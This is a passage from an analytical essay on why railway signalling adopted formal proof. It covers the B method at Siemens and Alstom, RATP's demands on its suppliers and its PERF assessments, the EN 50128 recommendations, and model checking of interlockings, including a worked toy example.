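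In New York, Siemens used B for the Canarsie Line, where trains with the new radio-based control shared the track with trains that lacked it. Essamé and Dollé write that the critical software on board the trains was larger than all of Line 14's critical software combined. A team of four produced it in little more than a year, though two of them had never done a B development and hardly anyone on the team had worked on Météor. If "larger" means lines of code and a working year is 1,600 hours, each line took around five minutes of work, compared with some 13 hours for each verified line of SACEM. This comparison overstates B's advantage, because tools wrote many of the lines in New York and the SACEM team was reconstructing a program that others had written, but even a much smaller improvement would have changed the economics of formal development.

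Siemens claims that B is cheaper than conventional methods over the whole process, from specification to validation and sometimes certification. Essamé and Dollé explain that Météor had already caused no significant overspending, because dropping unit tests and finding errors earlier made up for the cost of learning the method. They give no budgets and no conventional project to compare with, and both were B experts working for Siemens. The company's later use of B is more persuasive than its claim. Siemens extended B to all its critical software, and *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* lists later projects for Paris Line 1, São Paulo and Barcelona. If B had been ruinously expensive, Siemens would have had little reason to keep using it after the contract that required it ended.

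### Urbalis 400

Alstom took reuse further by making B part of a standard product, Urbalis 400, a CBTC system that it adapts to each new line. In 2019 Alstom claimed more than 1,000 kilometres of metro equipped with the system, while Lecomte and colleagues give 1,250 kilometres. They count 100 or more "metros", an average of about 12 kilometres each, so they must mean lines rather than whole city networks.

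Engineers who reuse the program on a new line must still supply and check the new track data, and any change to the general program creates new proof obligations. But they do not have to prove again that the unchanged part of the braking program meets its specification. A new installation can use a proof that customers in other cities have already paid for, as long as the proof's assumptions also hold on the new line. A steeper gradient, a worse brake or a different rule for failed trains may invalidate one of those assumptions.

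### How a fixed cost shrinks

The argument that formal methods took hold in railway signalling because it has few suppliers starts from this saving. Lecomte puts the cost of turning Alstom's prototype B tool into an industrial one at €3 million over five years. According to Alstom (2022), a signalling project costs between €10 million and €1,000 million. Ignoring inflation, the tool programme therefore cost between 0.3% and 30% as much as a single project.

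| Projects sharing the cost | Cost per project | Share of a €10 million project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €3,000,000 | 30% |
| 10 | €300,000 | 3% |
| 100 | €30,000 | 0.3% |

The cost of the tool would have been a serious burden for a small first project, but negligible for a €1 billion project, even without any reuse.

Concentrating the market in fewer suppliers lowers the cost of proof per project only when suppliers cannot share that cost. Suppose the market offers 60 projects and every supplier must spend €3 million of its own on proof. Two equal suppliers would get 30 projects each and pay €100,000 per project, while ten would get six each and pay €500,000, five times as much. But if one toolmaker served all ten suppliers, the whole market would pay the €3 million once. That is €50,000 per project, less than two suppliers would pay if each built its own tools.

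Signalling suppliers could share the cost of the tool, Atelier B, and did not pay most of it themselves. Lecomte lists RATP, SNCF and INRETS as backers of the €3 million programme, and Bonvoisin's presentation adds GEC Alsthom and the software company Steria as partners. ClearSy says Atelier B would not have been developed without RATP. Siemens reports that Météor caused no significant overspending, but public bodies had already paid for much of the tool.

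Training, refinement software and the proven models were harder to share. The models belonged to the supplier and gave it an advantage on the next contract. The training and software became more widely available over time. ClearSy did B work for others, and Atelier B later offered automatic refinement, which Siemens had first developed for itself, through a tool called BART. A newcomer today could buy or borrow much of what Siemens and Alstom had to learn, but not their finished products.

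High volume is also not enough to make a company adopt proof. *Experiences in Using B and UML in Industrial Development* (Oliver, 2006) describes a trial of B on part of the phone software at Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones. Compared with a conventional method, the B version took about 150 per cent more time to design but 30 per cent less time overall, and the code had about 5 per cent as many errors. Nokia could have spread the cost over hundreds of millions of phones. Yet Oliver wrote that verification and proof were uncommon in that environment, where nobody regarded a phone as safety-critical and many tools were prohibitively expensive. This was a single small trial, and he withheld the absolute figures. Still, if low volume were the main obstacle to proof, phones should have been an easier market than metros.

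### Which came first

Signalling is a concentrated business today, but concentration two decades or more after Line 14 cannot have caused a decision that RATP and Matra made in 1995. In February 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger of the Siemens and Alstom rail businesses, in part because it would have weakened competition in signalling. In 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority allowed Hitachi to buy Thales's signalling business only if Hitachi sold its own main-line signalling business in Britain, France and Germany. Both authorities feared that buyers would have too little choice.

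The market of the 1990s was concentrated in a different way. ter Beek and colleagues describe how railways moved from protected markets, in which national companies bought from national manufacturers, to an open market based on international standards. France had few suppliers before B arrived, but a protected home market offers few new metro lines, and the fixed-cost argument depends on having many projects, regardless of the number of suppliers. Siemens adopted B before it got the contracts in San Juan, Hong Kong, New York and Barcelona, which gave it more projects to spread its costs over. The hundred lines of Urbalis 400 also came after the adoption of B.

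*The B Method* describes Alstom's KVB, a train protection system for SNCF, as 60,000 lines of B and 22,000 of Ada, installed on 6,000 trains since 1993. Because one proof served the whole fleet, KVB supports the idea that spreading the cost helped early on, but the volume came from a single large national customer rather than a supplier's share of the world market.

The supplier explanation has most trouble explaining why companies in the same market behaved differently. Bonvoisin writes that Alstom and Siemens were the only signalling suppliers using B in the early 2000s. Ansaldo and Thales also won work on the Paris metro, but RATP had to arrange for their software to be proved without changing their usual development process. All four sold to the same operator, in the same market with few sellers.

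All three members of the SACEM consortium, GEC Alsthom (now Alstom), Matra and CSEE, went through the same difficult checking of the same software. Alstom had also worked with Abrial on the first B tool, and Matra's customer for Line 14, RATP, insisted on B. Nothing comparable appears in the record for CSEE, which became part of Ansaldo and now belongs to Hitachi. Reuse is a good explanation of why Alstom and Siemens kept B, but their adoption of it depended less on the number of suppliers than on what RATP was prepared to demand and pay for.

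## What the Paris operator demanded of its suppliers

RATP insisted on B for Line 14, helped pay for the B tool, and assessed the software's safety itself. Few buyers have so much say over how a supplier works. Paris is therefore a good case for studying the effect of a demanding operator, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of a demanding assessor because RATP was both.

RATP carried out its own checks in addition to relying on Matra's proof. Boulanger reports in *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* that RATP's assessment laboratory built 23 models of the line's safety functions, used them to choose tests, and ran 5,000 tests on a real-time simulator. The laboratory made 400 safety remarks on the software specifications and recorded 110 anomalies in the safety software.

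The 110 anomalies are hard to reconcile with ClearSy's claim that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete. Boulanger does not say when the anomalies were found or how many were safety-critical, only that the developers corrected all the safety-critical ones before releasing the latest version. Some may come from versions that Matra had not finished proving. Others may come from software that correctly followed a wrong specification, which would fit the larger number of remarks about the specifications.

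### From requirement to encouragement

When RATP began to renew its older metro lines in the early 2000s, it could no longer insist on B, because European procurement rules required fair competition for public contracts and only Siemens and Alstom used the method. It instead asked bidders to prove safety with B or with another method of "equivalent proving capacity". Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, report that RATP had to remove this clause too. Bonvoisin quotes the clause without mentioning its removal, but Dmitrieva agrees that RATP could by then only encourage formal proof.

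The change works as a rough experiment, because the operator still wanted proof but could no longer require it. The table combines Boulanger's list of suppliers and methods with Bonvoisin's record of who used proof and for what.

| Train control equipment | Supplier | How the supplier wrote it | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | Matra | B | Supplier |
| Line 1 | Siemens | B | Supplier |
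| Line 3, on board | Siemens | B | Supplier |
| Line 3, trackside | Ansaldo | SCADE | Supplier, with RATP's tool |
| Line 5, on board | Areva-TA | SCADE | RATP |
| Line 5, trackside | Siemens | B | Supplier |
| Line 13 | Thales | SCADE | RATP |

SCADE is a design tool in which engineers draw a program as connected blocks and generate code from the drawing. Bonvoisin calls it semi-formal because suppliers used it without proof, while Boulanger lists it with the formal methods. Its diagrams have an exact meaning, so engineers can prove properties of them, but a supplier can generate code without proving anything.

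Siemens, which had already invested in learning B, kept using it. None of the other three suppliers wrote its software in B for these contracts. Areva-TA chose SCADE for the trains on Line 5, although *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) names it, with Alstom and Siemens, as one of the main developers of safety-critical software in B. Neither source explains this choice, but knowing B was evidently not enough to make a supplier use it.

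Procurement law did not stop a bidder from offering B. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) describes how ClearSy did so when it bid to build the platform door controls for Line 1. The company submitted a B model of its understanding of the job and animated the model on screen to show RATP what it was proposing. ClearSy had already used B for a trial of platform doors on Line 13, where the controllers handled about 96,000 trains in eight months without an observed fault. But ClearSy's business depends on B, so its bid is weak evidence of what an ordinary signalling supplier would do.

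### Proof after the supplier has finished

RATP responded by separating proof from development. It asked Prover Technology for the Prover Certifier tools, which can prove properties of software not written with proof in mind. Ansaldo used the tools for its trackside computer on Line 3, and Thales used them for the interlockings it supplied to RATP. From 2010, RATP's own laboratory also used such proofs in its assessments, under the name PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model").

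In PERF, a translator first turns the supplier's code or SCADE diagrams into a mathematical model written in HLL, a language for describing programs that repeat the same cycle of reading inputs and calculating outputs. The assessors add the properties the software must have and their assumptions about its surroundings. A proof engine then tries to show that each property holds in every cycle. If it finds a sequence of inputs that violates a property, the assessors have to work out whether the program or their assumptions are wrong.

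Blanc and Ordioni illustrate the proof with a counter that runs from 0 to 10 and then returns to 0. The engine proves by induction that the counter never exceeds 10. It checks that the counter starts at or below 10, and that if the counter is between 0 and 10 in one cycle, it will be between 0 and 10 in the next. These two checks cover every cycle, however long the program runs.

Induction can fail even when the property is true. Suppose the assessors want to prove only that the counter never equals 12. If the proof assumes only that the counter is not 12 in the present cycle, the engine must consider the case where it is 11, from which the program would count up to 12. The counter never actually reaches 11, but nothing in the proof's assumptions rules it out. The assessors can rule it out by adding the earlier result that the counter never exceeds 10. They can also assume the property for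 two cycles in a row, which works here because no value of the counter leads to 11.

Finding such additional facts for a real program is much harder. Blanc and Ordioni warn that a proof can take a long time, end without an answer and require "sharp proof engineering skills". Bonvoisin, however, lists ease of use among PERF's strengths. The models can also be large. Describing the track for one of Line 5's five trackside computers took 150,000 lines of HLL.

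Dmitrieva's slides give an example from Line 13. One requirement defines which end of the train counts as the front, based on which driver's cab is active and whether the train has been ordered to reverse. If no cab is active, the computer keeps the last value. To turn the requirement into a formula, the assessors needed to know the value at start-up, when there is no last value to keep. The specification gave cab A as the front, but the code gave cab B. A reader could easily miss this difference, but the assessors had to choose one of the two cabs to complete the formula. Dmitrieva does not say whether the difference was dangerous.

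PERF changes almost nothing for programmers at a supplier that does not use proof. They write and test the software as before, and RATP's laboratory needs their code and specifications. But the laboratory does most of its work after the supplier's own validation, so the supplier may learn of a mistake only when it thinks it has finished, whereas a developer using B would find it while writing the program.

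Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe errors that validation had missed, in time to correct them before the software entered service. He says that applying PERF to a product for the first time costs about as much as conventional validation, and that it brings savings when the software changes. Replacing validation tests with proof reduced the overall validation workload by roughly 25 per cent. These are RATP's claims about its own method, which it also uses in assessments for outside customers. Bonvoisin does not say how many errors were found or describe them.

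### Checking the data

RATP also wanted proof for configuration data, where B had worked less well. On Line 14, software and data were part of the same B project, but the theorem prover was not designed to go through large tables of values. A separate program for checking the data had more than 300,000 lines of C++ and was too difficult to adapt to other metro lines.

RATP therefore backed a general tool, OVADO, which reads data in several formats and evaluates rules written in B's mathematical language. A rule might require every train type to have exactly one minimum departure speed. OVADO checks the line's data against the safety rules. It also compares the original data with the version the supplier has converted for its computers, to catch errors such as a gradient of 3 per cent becoming 0.3 per cent. In an early trial on Line 13 data, OVADO checked 125 rules in five minutes. RATP has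 since used it on Lines 1, 3, 5 and 9. It could do so even though some of the suppliers did not use B, because OVADO checks the data and not the program.

Other companies adopted data checking without RATP requiring it. Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel describe a similar tool that Alstom decided to build and then used on projects in Mexico, Toronto, São Paulo and Panama. It checked up to 50,000 spreadsheet cells against up to 200 rules in about ten minutes. They mention no operator that asked for it. Lecomte and colleagues add that certification bodies and several operators accept such checks, which is weaker than demanding them. Operator demand seems to matter more where proof would change how a supplier writes software than where it replaces months of tedious work.

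### An assessor by choice

According to Bonvoisin, French law changed how urban railways obtained permission to run in 2002. The safety demonstration had to be fully open to scrutiny and had to compare the new system with a reference system. An independent assessor had to judge whether the system complied with the regulations, the European standards and the state of the art. The rules covered new systems, substantial changes and systems already in service.

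RATP chose to keep its own assessment laboratory, although it could have left the work to that outside body. Blanc and Ordioni describe this as company policy, not a legal duty. The laboratory dates from 1990 and had about 30 staff in 2014. With a permanent team, the use of proof depended less on a few enthusiasts than it had at IBM's Hursley laboratory, where the use of Z faded after its supporters moved on.

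Octys, the CBTC system RATP uses on several lines, is meant to let RATP replace one supplier's equipment with another's. RATP and the suppliers wrote the common specification together, but the suppliers kept some of their designs secret from one another. As a result, some of the system's safety constraints rested on expert review, with no document to justify them. A new supplier might misread such a constraint and build equipment that it believed was safe but that was unsafe when combined with the existing equipment. In 2016 RATP started a project to prove the safety of the whole Octys system, using an approach ClearSy had already tried in New York.

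### What other operators asked for

New York City Transit, which runs the subway, wanted a proof that its new signalling for the Flushing Line would be safe as a whole. ClearSy built a model in Event-B, a method related to B for describing complete systems, including trains, trackside equipment and people.

An operator can use such a proof to learn what each supplier must guarantee. One property, in simplified form, is that no train runs over unlocked points. To prove it, ClearSy would need three facts: the onboard computer keeps the train within its movement authority, the trackside computer extends that authority only over locked points, and the interlocking never unlocks points that an authority covers. Without the third fact the proof fails, because the interlocking could unlock the points after the train had received permission to cross them, even if the onboard and trackside computers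 both worked as specified. The operator must therefore get this guarantee from whoever supplies the interlocking.

Such proofs suit the operator better than they suit any one supplier, because the operator has to make everybody's equipment work together. They also leave suppliers free to write their software as they like. According to ter Beek and colleagues, ClearSy reused much of the first model when New York City Transit commissioned a second project with a different interlocking. The operator therefore benefited from repetition, as Siemens and Alstom had with their products.

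Other organisations made smaller requests of RATP's laboratory. RFF, which then owned France's main-line tracks, engaged it to examine about 150,000 lines of hand-written Ada in a radio block centre, the computer that sends movement authorities to main-line trains. One property to be checked was that whenever a train changed from a restricted mode to full supervision, the computer had recorded the track ahead as clear. A US transport authority that Dmitrieva does not name hired the laboratory as independent assessor on a project that included formal verification of interlockings. The Stockholm transit authority also hired it as an assessor, but Dmitrieva does not say whether that job involved proof.

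*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes how engineers prepared the data for Belgian interlockings by hand. The expert who wrote the data also ran the tests, and the engineer in charge of the project reviewed the result. The paper notes that this was still the normal procedure even though European norms strongly recommended formal methods. It does not record what the Belgian railway asked of its engineers or suppliers, so it is better evidence that the recommendation had little effect than that an operator's demand would have had more.

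### "Highly recommended" does not mean mandatory

ter Beek and colleagues write that EN 50128 placed formal methods among the mandatory techniques for the most critical software. The standard's own tables contradict this. Boulanger reproduces several of them from the final draft of the 2011 edition. They grade each technique separately for each SIL, using M for mandatory, HR for highly recommended and R for recommended. Formal methods are R at SIL 1 and 2 and HR at SIL 3 and 4. The grade M goes to other techniques, such as dividing a program into modules.

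The tables also state which choices are acceptable at SIL 3 and 4.

| Stage of development | What the developers must use | Can they comply without formal methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | At least one of formal methods, modelling, a structured methodology or decision tables | Yes |
| Architecture | An approved combination, such as defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one further technique | Yes |
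| Design and coding | Modules, components, coding standards and a strongly typed language, plus either formal methods or modelling | Yes |

In the standard, "modelling" covers formal methods but also state diagrams, data flow diagrams and sequence diagrams. A supplier can write its requirements as decision tables, draw its design as a state diagram and meet these parts of the standard at SIL 4 without any formal proof. For verification, the standard highly recommends formal proof but also accepts testing combined with traceability, which means linking every requirement to the code and tests that cover it. Bonvoisin confirms that suppliers were allowed to rely on testing alone, and partly blames this for their choice of semi-formal methods.

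The published edition could differ in detail from the final draft, but later descriptions agree on the grade. ClearSy's *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems* (2024) calls formal methods "highly recommended" for railways at SIL 3 and 4, and reserves "mandatory" for the top levels of the Common Criteria. ClearSy would gain from a legal requirement to use formal methods, which makes its more modest wording somewhat more credible. Even ter Beek and colleagues go on to call the provision a recommendation.

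EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in November 2023 (NEK, *Railway Applications*, 2023) and extended the same rules to software on rolling stock. The change will take time to reach the railway. The Slovak standards office set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing its edition of EN 50128 (ÚNMS SR, *Dráhové aplikácie*, 2024). A draft in iTeh Standards' *Cross-functional Software Standard for Railways* applies the new standard in full to existing systems only after major modifications.

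Accounts differ on what EN 50716 changed for formal methods. According to ter Beek and colleagues, it confirms the earlier recommendations and puts more weight on formal and semi-formal modelling. Ansys (2025), which sells SCADE, also lists new guidance on modelling among the main changes. MathWorks, another maker of modelling tools, says formal methods are now highly recommended at every SIL. If so, the change affects the less critical software, because formal methods were already highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. None of these sources says formal methods have become mandatory, and more guidance on modelling may make it easier to comply without formal proof.

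### Did assessors cause the adoption, or inherit it?

EN 50128 first took effect in 2001, too late to explain the use of proof on SACEM or Line 14, but it could have led other suppliers to adopt proof afterwards.

The Paris contracts offer little support for that. Ansaldo, Areva-TA and Thales all worked after 2001, under a standard that highly recommended formal methods, and all three chose SCADE for their train control software. Ansaldo added proof with a tool that RATP supplied. Bonvoisin records that on Line 13 and on the trains of Line 5, proof was part of RATP's own assessment, not the supplier's safety case. The legally required outside assessor may have welcomed more proof, but the standard's tables did not require suppliers to provide it.

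EN 50128 probably helped suppliers that already used B. Formal proof can replace component tests and some integration tests. This saves money only if the assessor accepts proof in place of those tests, and a standard that recommends proof makes acceptance easier. But RATP had accepted this substitution on Line 14 three years before the standard existed.

Assessors also have reasons to find proof inconvenient. Boulanger, who worked for the French certification body CERTIFER, lists questions that formal methods raise under EN 50128: what replaces the measure of test coverage if proof replaces tests, how a developer can show that the chosen properties cover the whole model, and whether a model can replace written documents for software that must be maintained for 40 years. Suppliers that use ordinary tests have familiar answers to such questions, but those that use proof may have to work them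 out with their assessors. CLEARSY describes the safety demonstration as a document in natural language that has to convince a human expert, so even a complete proof needs a written argument to accompany it.

Operator demand explains more, including the investment in B, Matra's use of it, and the proofs that RATP later added to other companies' software. It also fits what happened when the demand weakened, since suppliers without an established B product did not go as far as building by proof. It does not explain why data checking spread so easily, or why Siemens continued, which the reuse of its existing models explains better.

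The demand also depended on RATP being an unusual customer. Blanc and Ordioni put its engineering workforce at about 2,500, and its long renewal programme let one laboratory use the same tools on line after line. A city that buys one metro line every thirty years would have few later changes from which to recover PERF's high initial cost. Such a city can hire ClearSy or RATP's laboratory, as other operators have done, but it first needs someone on its staff who knows that proof is worth asking for.

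## Interlockings in Paris, Sweden and elsewhere: a different method for a different problem

RATP began renewing its interlockings in 2001, three years after Line 14 opened with software written in B. It tried B for the interlockings too, using it to model the principles of interlocking. According to Bonvoisin, RATP found the approach not fully adequate, because B was far too different from signalling engineers' usual skills and no supplier had built a computer interlocking with it.

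The problem with skills arose because programmers write train protection programs, whereas signalling engineers work out the logic of an interlocking, in tables of routes or in diagrams descended from relay circuits. B gave programmers another way of programming, but signalling engineers would have had to learn an unfamiliar trade to use it. Researchers have translated relay diagrams into B, so the language itself could express the logic. Ter Beek and colleagues report that when Thales Austria and the University of Southampton modelled an interlocking in Event-B, signalling engineers found a graphical version easier to understand than text. Even Alstom, which had plenty of B experts, did not use formal methods to develop its interlockings, because the interlockings followed old principles inherited from relay logic.

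One braking program can serve a whole fleet, but every station has its own layout and configuration data. Checking the finished interlocking can reveal errors in both the program and the data. However, *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi, 2024) points out that the result applies only to that station, so engineers have to repeat the check at the next one. This is practical only if the check needs little human help, and model checking is largely automatic.

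### Two signals and one set of points

Suppose two routes share a set of points. Route A needs the points to lie straight, and route B needs them to diverge. Each route has its own signal, and the two signals must never be green together. A toy interlocking follows four rules.

| Event | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signal A clears | Points are straight and unlocked | A turns green and the points lock |
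| Signal B clears | Points are diverging and unlocked | B turns green and the points lock |
| Points move | Points are unlocked | Points change position |
| Train leaves the points | Its signal is green | Its signal turns red and the points unlock |

At the start, both signals are red, and the points are straight and unlocked. Two signals that can each be red or green, points with two positions, and a lock that is on or off make 16 combinations. A model checker begins with the starting state, applies every rule allowed there, and does the same with each new state until no more appear. It finds only four states: both signals red with the points unlocked in either position, A green with the points locked straight, and B green with the points locked diverging. None has two green signals, so the property holds.

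If the designer had forgotten to lock the points when A turns green, the model checker would return this sequence: A turns green, the points move, and B turns green. A signalling engineer can follow that sequence on a track plan.

Induction avoids the need to list the states. As with the counter in RATP's tutorial, the tool checks that the property is true at the start and that no rule can make it false. For the correct design, the first check succeeds but the second fails on a state in which A is green while the points are unlocked and diverging. Only one signal is green, so the property is true, but the rules now allow B to turn green as well. The program never reaches that state, but the property alone does not exclude it, because it rules out only the four combinations with two green signals and leaves the other 12. Assuming the property for two cycles in a row was enough for the counter,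 but no number of cycles is enough here, because the points could move back and forth indefinitely while A stayed green.

The remedy is to prove the property together with a second statement, that the points are locked whenever a signal is green. A signal can turn green only when the points are unlocked, so the second statement guarantees that the other signal is red. The points can move only when they are unlocked, and moving them changes no signal. When a train leaves, its signal turns red and the points unlock. This would break the second statement if the other signal were green, but the original property rules that out. The two statements can be proved together by this kind of induction, but neither can be proved alone.

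The two statements still allow A to be green while the points are locked in the diverging position, which would send the train the wrong way. To rule this out, the engineers must also prove that whenever a signal is green, the points are set correctly for its route. They have to think of that requirement themselves, because the tool checks only the properties they give it.

James, Moller and Roggenbach, in *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, describe the same kind of false alarm in their early experiments on two small interlockings. Some properties remained unproved because the tool kept finding violations that started from states the program could not reach.

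### From 16 combinations to 2 × 10⁹⁰

An interlocking with 300 yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. A computer listing a billion per second would need more than 10⁷³ years to list them all. Most may be unreachable, but the reachable ones can still be far too many to list. In *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016), Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues verified a small Belgian station with a general-purpose model checker, but it could not handle larger stations.

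Interlocking logic is mostly local, which offers one way to reduce the problem. Whether two signals at the north end of a station conflict seldom depends on points at the south end. James and colleagues' tool starts with the variables named in a property, adds every variable that the program uses to calculate them, and repeats this until it finds no more. It then deletes the rest of the program. Each line of the program, called a rung, calculates one variable. In their two interlockings, the deletion reduced the average number of rungs from 331 to 60 and from 238 to 25. Leaving inputs aside, 238 variables have about 4 × 10⁷¹ combinations, while 25 have about 34 million. James and colleagues also proved that the reduced program has the property exactly when the full program does. In a related approach, Limbrée and colleagues split large stations into parts that they could check separately.

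Another improvement came from SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. For the induction step, the tool generates a formula stating that the property holds now, that the program runs for one cycle, and that the property then fails. If no values make the formula true, the step is proved for every state at once. For an interlocking with 300 variables, the formula needs about 600, half for the state before the cycle and half for the state after, plus the inputs. A solver can still take impractically long in the worst case, but ter Beek and colleagues credit the combination of SAT solving and induction with making larger stations verifiable after 2000.

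Engineers can also use a SAT solver to look for a violation within a fixed number of cycles from the start, which is known as bounded model checking. In the faulty toy interlocking, a limit of two cycles would miss the error that a limit of three would reveal, so passing such a check does not prove that the interlocking is safe. James and colleagues could check about 2,000 cycles, which would cover less than 17 minutes of operation if each cycle took half a second. Prover Technology and Systerel combine bounded checking with induction in their commercial tools, so that the result covers operation of any length.

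### Sweden, Paris and the French main line

Proof of interlockings began before these solvers were available. ter Beek and colleagues trace it to work published in 1990 that used a method invented by the Swedish logician Gunnar Stålmarck. The method assumes that a formula is false and draws the simplest consequences. If these do not produce a contradiction, it picks a variable, tries both values, and keeps whatever follows in both cases. A formula with many variables is still quick to prove if few of these trials have to be nested inside one another. During the 1990s the Swedish companies Industrilogik and Prover Technology turned the method into commercial tools for checking interlockings.

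The Swedish work shows that proof could start in signalling without B, without RATP and before EN 50128 existed. It explains less about why the customers wanted proof. ter Beek and colleagues name Sweden's rail administration and the Stockholm metro among the users of Prover's later tool, along with railways in Norway, Britain, New York and Canada. They got some of their information on the tools from Prover itself, and they do not say what share of each railway's interlockings engineers checked this way. Between 2018 and 2020, Systerel's model checker verified interlockings in a project by Ansaldo for Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration.

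In Paris, Thales designed its computer interlockings as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to show changes of state. RATP used model checking to add proof to these designs. Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008), in *Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, proved that the existing interlocking on line 3bis allowed neither collisions nor derailments. They first had to restate both hazards in terms of the interlocking's inputs, such as whether a track section is occupied, and its outputs, such as whether a signal is green. A rule about colliding trains must become rules about sections and signals, together with assumptions about how trains behave.

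Behnia and colleagues wanted to cut costs by replacing testing with certified proofs in the approval of SIL 4 interlockings. They wrote that decades of experience had shown intensive testing to be very safe, but also very expensive. RATP, the operator in both cases, had turned to further proof on SACEM for safety reasons, because unsafe behaviour had appeared after validation.

ter Beek and colleagues date the line 3bis trial, in which RATP ran proof alongside conventional testing, to 2009. That was probably the final trial before regular use, since Behnia and colleagues had already published their proof and ClearSy's *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems* dates the start of the work to November 2007. Bonvoisin lists proofs for interlockings on line 1 in 2009 and 2010, lines 8 and 12 in 2011 and 2012, and line 4 in 2013. All of them formed part of the safety case, unlike the proof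 for Line 13's train control.

SNCF adopted a similar approach for ARGOS, its programme to replace ageing interlockings on the French main-line network with digital ones. The tenders required HLL, the modelling language that RATP's laboratory also uses. According to ter Beek and colleagues, Systerel's tool has been used to check ARGOS interlockings from Hitachi and Thales since 2023, and the work was still under way in 2026. In April 2025, *Argos system brought into use by Hitachi Rail* (Smith, 2025) reported that the Hitachi consortium had commissioned its first installation at a pilot site. According to SNCF's *Our interlocking systems are going digital*, the first line to use ARGOS was the 20 kilometres between Réding and Saverne, where it started on 23 November 2025. Railway Supply's *Slashing infrastructure costs Alstom activates ARGOS digital interlocking on key HSR route* reports that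 Alstom has put its own version into service at Montbard, near Dijon, but ter Beek and colleagues describe the proof only for Hitachi and Thales.

ter Beek and colleagues write that RATP, SNCF, Alstom and Siemens now check interlockings by model checking as a matter of routine, though railways in Belgium and Britain were slower to rely on such checks.

### How closed is the domain?

Interlockings strongly support the explanation that railways adopted proof because they are a closed domain. Their logic consists largely of yes-or-no values, so a solver can cover every case. Most properties depend on a small part of the station, so the tool can ignore the rest. The principles have also changed little since the relay era, so engineers can write them down once and apply them to many stations. James and colleagues work with about 350 such principles. Train protection also has to deal with speeds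 and distances, and its developers had to guide thousands of proofs by hand.

Computer chips, like interlockings, have circuits that consist of yes-or-no values, and chip design is the main industrial use of model checking. Many chips have no role in safety, so the use of model checking seems to depend more on a finite design than on a fail-safe tradition.

A closed domain was not enough, however. Interlocking logic was already finite in 1978, when computers began to run it, but larger stations became verifiable only after 2000, with better solvers and faster computers. Belgian interlockings are as finite as Parisian ones, but Belgian engineers were still checking their data by hand six years after RATP's trial on line 3bis.

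The domain is also less closed than the interlocking's logic suggests. When a signal fails at red, staff may authorise a driver to pass it under written rules. The interlocking may then no longer protect the train, and safety depends on people following those rules. Bonvoisin's plan for a complete proof of a metro's signalling would derive requirements for the operating rules as well as for the equipment, but the proof could not establish that staff will follow them.

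Engineers can include some failures in the model. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* describes how Thales and RATP extended their proof to degraded operation. For instance, if a track sensor fails and reports an empty section as occupied, the solver can treat the report as one more possible input. It is harder to be sure that the engineers have listed every failure and every way staff might respond to it.

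Even a closed domain has to be described correctly. In December 2019 a TGV crossed points at La Milesse, in western France, at 165 km/h, although the limit was 100. The train protection system had displayed a limit of 170 because of a data error that verification had missed. ter Beek and colleagues report that the evaluator then called for formal proof tools. Such a tool could have found the error if it had compared the data with the correct limit, but not if the limit was wrong in every document it checked.

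National rules divide the domain further. European railways tried to harmonise their interlockings in two projects, from 1999 to 2006 and from 2008 to 2012. A third, EULYNX, has been standardising the interfaces between signalling components since 2014. SNCF still has its own engineering framework for ARGOS, and RFI, which manages the Italian network, is developing another in which engineers write the logic in restricted everyday language. Cimatti and colleagues are trying to prove RFI's general logic once for all stations. Engineers would then not have to repeat the whole proof at each station, but they would still have to formalise each country's rules. The closed domain therefore explains why proof is feasible and takes fairly little work within one railway, but does little to explain which railways chose to use it.

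### Relays that outlast computers

RATP's interlockings are a good test of whether long asset lives favour formal proof, because the relay installations and the computers that replaced them have very different service lives.

RATP started the renewal in 2001 because its installations were ageing and production of the NS1, the safety relay they used, was under threat. By the end of the first contract for computer interlockings, it thought the technology less suitable than before. Bonvoisin's presentation gives three reasons. The interlockings ran on commercial computers that would last no more than 20 years, their software tied RATP to a single supplier, and RATP still had to keep its relay skills because so many relay interlockings would remain in use.

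RATP therefore developed a hybrid interlocking called PHPI instead of a fully computerised one. It uses a new relay, the CRIS, made from standard industrial electronic components. Bonvoisin expected the CRIS to be cheaper than the NS1 and available from several manufacturers. RATP also adapted its PERF tools to read relay circuit drawings, so that it could prove that the wiring was safe.

The work took a long time. RATP began research on proving relay designs in the late 2000s. In 2016 Bonvoisin expected the first PHPI to enter service by the end of that year with conventional verification and the full concept, including proof, to follow by 2019. Blanc and Ordioni report that the first PHPI entered service in 2018, and in 2019 they still listed the translator for relay drawings among the tools to be improved. ter Beek and colleagues date Systerel's verification of the PHPI family to between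 2024 and 2026.

An interlocking's long life can make proof more valuable. If a junction keeps the same layout for 60 years, its owner might install relays once but would need three generations of 20-year computers. A proof of the logic could serve all three, provided the engineers had kept the logic separate from any one supplier's program. The layout may also change in that time, and an automatic check is easy to repeat after each change. The designers also retire while the installation is still in use. Alstom found the knowledge behind its relay-based interlockings hard to maintain, because it depended on a few highly skilled people, and looked for a way to write it down formally.

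But long life also delays the introduction of proof. A railway with 1,000 interlockings that each last 50 years would replace 20 a year, so even if it required proof for every new one, half would still be without it after 25 years. Some of RATP's first interlocking proofs coincided with line extensions that needed new equipment in any case, such as the one to Pointe du Lac on line 8 in 2011. The older installations could stay in service unchanged.

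RATP's experience suggests that long equipment life makes a proof more useful once it exists, but slows the spread of proof to other installations. Long life is unlikely to explain why railways adopted proof more than other industries did, particularly since chip makers replace their designs every few years and use model checking heavily. A translator for relay drawings could shorten the delay by letting an operator check an old installation without replacing it. The check would be reliable only if the drawings still matched the wiring after decades of repairs.

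## Two suppliers that adopted only part: General Electric in Italy and Siemens in Britain

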